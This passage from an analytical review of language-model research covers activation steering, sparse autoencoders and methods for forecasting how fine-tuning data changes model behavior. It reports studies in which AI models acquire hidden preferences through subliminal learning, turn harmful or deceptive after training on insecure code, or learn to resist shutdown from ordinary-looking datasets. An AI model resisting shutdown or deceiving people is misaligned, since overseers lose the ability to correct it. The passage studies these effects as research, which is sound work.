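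Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether SAEs help with steering at all. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, simple baselines often beat them, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports better results on the same kind of test when the features have more accurate labels. With several sets of labels, SAE steering matched LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the parameters. Poor labels may therefore explain part of the earlier failure.

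*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) tests the underlying idea more directly by comparing a sparse autoencoder with one that differs only in its training penalty. Both could steer three models toward the target, but the second caused up to 4.9 times as much unintended movement. This supports the case for sparsity, though the researchers measured movement in the models' internal representations, which may not match changes in the text a user reads.

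### Strengthening experts in a reasoning model

*Two Experts*, which lists Wang as first author, steers a model by strengthening some of its experts. This method requires no vector or SAE.

To choose the experts, Wang and colleagues relied on two markers that DeepSeek-R1 produces, one when it begins to reason and another when it stops. For each expert, they measured how strongly its use coincides with a marker, on a scale from −1 (never together) to 1 (always together):

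nPMI = log₂[p(marker, expert) / (p(marker) × p(expert))] / −log₂ p(marker, expert)

An expert's final score is its value for the opening marker, minus its values for the closing marker and for the word "Alternatively", which often signals a change of approach. The two highest-scoring experts on mathematics problems were expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29.

Strengthening these two experts produced the gain of three problems on the 2025 competition, but a prompt placed before the reasoning and a method that restricts certain reasoning words did just as well. The new method did best only on the 2024 competition, which was used to choose its settings. On a second model, Qwen3-235B, it gained two problems out of 30 in 2025 and none in 2024.

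Too much strengthening sharply reduced accuracy. With five experts instead of two, the multiplier of 64 cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the 2024 problems to 50%, and a multiplier of 512 cut it to zero. The model produced meaningless repetition, much as the Gemma chatbot had under strong steering.

### The cost of stronger control

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, studied this pattern across several methods. Wang is the fifth author. They observe that steering and fine-tuning can both be written as a change to one step of the model's computation:

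next h = (W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb)

W and b are the model's parameters at that step, and m is the strength of the change. Steering alters only b, while fine-tuning can also alter W. Because m applies to each method, the researchers can vary it and compare the results.

They track two quantities. *Preference* is the model's leaning toward the wanted concept, such as a positive restaurant review over a negative one. *Utility* is its ability to write a coherent review at all. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to a matched positive and negative answer, then:

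preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

If P₊ is 0.06 and P₋ is 0.02, preference is 1.10 and utility is −2.44. If stronger steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference doubles to 2.20 but utility falls to −4.60. The model now favors the positive review more strongly but is much less likely to write either review.

On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose roughly linearly with m at first, then leveled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved away from 0 in either direction. Both patterns appeared with steering, LoRA and direct changes to the parameters.

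To explain this, Xu and colleagues hypothesize that training teaches a model to handle activations within a certain region, and that a large push moves them outside it, where the later layers no longer work properly. Curves based on this idea fit the data closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases (1 is a perfect fit). But each preference curve has nine adjustable constants, so a good fit is weak evidence for the geometric explanation. The utility measure is also narrow, because it counts only two prepared answers. A model that wrote a different but good review would score badly.

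Independent work supports this trade-off. Morise's *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used SAE features to make Llama-3.1-8B ask particular kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Stronger steering produced more questions of the right kind, but eventually made them less fluent. For five of the seven kinds, however, moderate steering improved control while fluency stayed high.

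STA's sparse autoencoder may remove unrelated concepts from a steering vector, but if Xu and colleagues are right, even a vector without them will damage the output when applied too strongly. They did not test STA, but its loss of fluency at high multipliers fits their account.

Their remedy, SPLIT, trains the change to favor the desired answer while keeping both answers probable. It usually gave the strongest control. On a combined score for control, instruction following and fluency, it beat the best competing method in four of six comparisons and lost narrowly in the other two, so it reduces the side effects of steering but doesn't eliminate them.

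Another option is to steer only when necessary. AutoSteer, which Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), does this for models that take images as well as text. It finds the layer that best separates safe from unsafe inputs, uses a small classifier there to estimate the risk of a toxic answer, and pushes the model to refuse only if the risk is high. Wu and colleagues report far fewer successful attacks and little loss of general ability on two models. The developer still has to choose the risk threshold. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) reports that lowering it reduced successful attacks but made the model less useful on ordinary tasks.

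## Predicting unintended behavior before training

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues use an operation much like steering to forecast how training on a given dataset would change a model, a task they call Data2Behavior. Developers usually discover a dataset's side effects only after paying for the training, and reading the data first may not reveal them. For example, a dataset of only number sequences can make a model more likely to name the panda as its favorite animal.

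### Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. Their paper later appeared in *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. They never give the student the instruction about owls, but after fine-tuning, the student often names the owl as its favorite animal.

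The same year, Jan Betley and colleagues described *emergent misalignment*, which starts from data with a narrow flaw. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehavior is broad but uneven from one question to the next.

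Wang and colleagues write that subliminal learning comes from the structure of the dataset, "largely independent of model architecture or optimization procedures". Other research contradicts both parts of that description. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) write that Cloud's team held that number sequences transmit a trait only when teacher and student share a base model. Feng and colleagues did find some transfer between different base models, but it was weak. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute this to models representing the same concept differently. When they steered OLMo toward a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had produced with that trait.

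The training method matters too. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student trained with LoRA, using the smallest possible addition to the parameters, named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that could change all its parameters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaks at a medium-sized addition and depends on LoRA. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each size and found that the effect weakened as the addition grew. They could also strengthen it by penalizing large parameter changes, so LoRA is not the only cause. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect often disappears when the system prompt differs between training and testing.

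Of the four preference datasets in *From Data to Behavior*, only the panda dataset consists of number sequences. Wang and colleagues don't name the model that generated them, so it is unclear whether teacher and student shared a base model. The other three datasets, on New York City, the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan, come from the work behind *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), which transferred preferences between model families using ordinary-looking text. Feng and colleagues report that such data keeps subtle traces of the preference, which human readers and AI judges can often find. One commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* wanted to reserve "subliminal" for the effect that does not transfer between models.

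### How MDF makes a forecast

The proposed method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), begins by running the untrained model on each example in the dataset. At every layer it records the hidden state of the last token, which can draw on information from all the tokens before it. It then averages these states over the n examples:

h_f^(ℓ) = (1/n) × Σᵢ h_i^(ℓ,T)

Here ℓ is the layer, i is the example and T is the position of its last token. The next step is to ask the untrained model a test question, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and add the average to its activations a at each layer:

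new a^(ℓ) = a^(ℓ) + α × h_f^(ℓ)

The coefficient α sets the strength. Suppose a dataset has two examples, with hidden states (1.0, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), which average to (0.8, 0.3). If α is 2, adding twice this average to a test activation of (0.5, 1.0) gives (2.1, 1.6).

Wang and colleagues sample ten answers to each question and use the percentage that name the panda as the forecast. MDF takes little compute because it changes no parameters. On one A100 graphics processor, the panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds, while fine-tuning took 2,519. In the four comparisons they report, MDF took 10% to 27% as long as training.

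MDF skips the subtraction that produces an ordinary steering vector. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage because it requires no matched pairs of wanted and unwanted examples. But subtraction also removes whatever the two sets of examples have in common. Without it, the panda average includes everything typical of a list of numbers, most of which is unrelated to pandas.

### Forecasts of preferences

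The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-14B that named each target.

| Target | Before training | After training | MDF forecast | Actual change (points) | Forecast change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% | +16.6 | +12.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | +5.8 | +7.6 |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% | +89.0 | +12.6 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | −72.4 | +7.2 |

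All four forecasts in the table are rises of 7 to 13 points, while the actual changes ranged from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. The forecasts for the panda and the United Kingdom are close to the actual results, but a developer who saw the Reagan forecast would expect a mild preference and get a model that names Reagan almost every time. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, MDF forecast 23.2% for the panda and training produced 63.4%. The forecasts in the table rank the four datasets correctly, although a random ordering would be correct one time in 24.

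New York City is the clearest failure, and the way Wang and colleagues choose α makes such a failure unavoidable. They try values from 0 to 8 and report the one that brings out the behavior most strongly while the model still writes coherently. Because an α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, the highest result can't be below the starting rate, apart from random variation, so MDF can't forecast a fall in the behavior.

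Fine-tuning on the control data, which were ordinary examples with no hidden preference, cut the New York rate even further, to 0.8%. The collapse thus came from fine-tuning in general, and the biased data may even have softened it slightly. MDF missed this drop too, forecasting no notable change from the control data. Wang and colleagues call the result an anomaly, describe the relationship between data, parameters and behavior as "subtle and complex", and leave it to future work.

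MDF beat every alternative they tried, but those comparisons were easy to win. A keyword search and GPT-4o unsurprisingly found nothing suspicious in the biased data, since keyword and AI filters had already screened it. Adding a random vector gave 1.7% for the panda, far below the untrained model's 13.4%. The random vector would have scored at least about 13.4% if they had chosen its strength by the same rule as MDF's.

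The Reagan data provide the best evidence that the average contains real information. Using only 4 of the 8,747 examples, MDF raised the Reagan rate from 9.4% to 15.6% with α at 1, and subtracting the average instead lowered it to 6.8%. But every example in that dataset came from a Reagan-loving teacher. A real dataset would mix a few such examples with many ordinary ones, and the average would dilute them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder and did not test it.

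MDF also does not account for how the developer will train the model. Given the cat sequences from Feng's experiment, it would make the same forecast for the student that named the cat 3% of the time and the one that named it 87%.

### Forecasts of unsafe answers

To test safety, Wang and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts from SafeEdit. Two small datasets each held 100 harmless instructions, one with instructions that touched on safety (such as the importance of data security) and the other with instructions that didn't (such as a request to describe a national park). Two larger datasets each held 6,000 examples of code, secure in one and insecure in the other.

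| Training data | Before training | After training | MDF forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about safety | 40.75% | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Instructions on other topics | 40.75% | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 45.40% | 44.85% |

The forecast for insecure code is accurate to within a point. But MDF ranked both instruction datasets as riskier than both code datasets, and training produced the opposite order. All four forecasts correctly predict an increase, but the rule for choosing α can't produce any other prediction. The first increase also amounts to only about two of the 200 prompts.

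Fine-tuning on secure code made the model less safe than fine-tuning on insecure code did, so this experiment did not reproduce emergent misalignment. If insecure code had taught the model to misbehave, secure code should have done less harm. It seems more likely that fine-tuning on almost anything weakened the model's refusals.

Reversing the sign of α raises a similar doubt about the forecasts. For the instructions about safety, adding twice the average gave 47.25% unsafe answers and subtracting it gave 48.00%. A vector that represented a specific risk should have opposite effects when added and subtracted, so this one may simply disturb the model. The results for instructions on other topics fit the theory better, with 52.10% unsafe answers after adding and 40.35% after subtracting. At an α of 3, both rates dropped to about 1%, but only because the model's output had collapsed.

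### Evidence from the activations

Wang and colleagues also looked for the hidden preference directly in the model's activations. They took 200 examples each from the biased and ordinary data and applied the *logit lens*, which converts a hidden state into the words it would make likely. "New York City" was about equally likely in both sets near the start of the examples, but became more likely in the biased set further into the text. They conclude that the model accumulates the signal as it processes the text. However, training removed the preference for New York City, so finding a preference in the activations is not enough to predict the effect of training.

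Independent research supports the idea that a vector can imitate training. Blank and colleagues measured how a teacher's activations shift when its system prompt gives it a favorite animal, then steered an untrained model with that shift. Across 16 animals, how well steering worked predicted how strongly a student would acquire the preference, with a correlation of 0.75 on Qwen2.5-7B. Steering failed completely for four animals, and students didn't learn those preferences either. Steering worked well for the peacock, but the student learned that preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two, which again shows that the training method matters.

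Their vector came from the teacher's prompt, which a developer checking someone else's dataset would not have. The same limitation applies to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), where the strength of the teacher's own preference explained 73.8% of the variation in how teachers ranked by transfer. MDF has to recover the preference from the data alone, which is harder.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From* is a closer parallel, as it tried to predict changes in a model's values from its training data. Text comparison failed to predict the effects of a dataset of buggy code, while a method based on activations had moderate success. As with MDF, a 1% sample of the data gave much the same forecast as all of it. The overall results were "somewhat inconclusive", which the researchers suspect may be due to the simplicity of their approximations. Some of the success may only reflect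 changes in a model's general tendency to refuse.

### Other ways to forecast the effects of training

ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, lists the paper by Wang and colleagues on its 2026 website but doesn't specify whether it is in the main program or a workshop. In the abstract there, they still claim "reliable prediction". They acknowledge in the paper that MDF needs access to a model's activations, which closed models don't provide, and that it evaluates a dataset as a whole without identifying the examples responsible.

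*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need activations. An AI auditor reads the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehavior. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with how often each kind of failure usually occurs and how the target model behaved before training. On models and datasets it had not seen, the method scored an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.653 for the best AI model that simply read the data and gave a forecast. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a case that goes wrong than to one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The test used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation.

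Chen and colleagues did not run MDF, because many of their target models are closed. They used the untrained model's rate of misaligned answers as the nearest substitute, and it scored only 0.410. This score is weak evidence of how well MDF would do, because the substitute ignores the training data.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From* notes that MDF also requires a developer to know what to look for. Someone who never asks about favorite animals will not discover the panda. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method that can find effects nobody thought to test for. It predicts which behaviors DPO will strengthen from the concepts a model computes as it reads the answer pairs. The company reports an R² of 0.9 between predicted and actual results, and can trace each effect to the examples behind it. In one public dataset, it found that stories presented as fiction were teaching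 models to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire sells a platform for this kind of work. Its results concern DPO, whereas Wang and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) have made a larger test of all these methods possible. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, they used automated search to create 6,575 datasets that look fairly ordinary but each induce one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. Of these datasets, 72% had the same effect on all five other models tried, which suggests that these side effects depend less on the particular model than subliminal learning from numbers does.

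They also asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick a behavior that each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%, which weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that leading AI models can't spot such risks by reading. Part of its lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. On the stricter test of naming the one behavior each dataset was built to produce, it scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Ye and colleagues cite MDF among the methods for screening training data but report no results for it.
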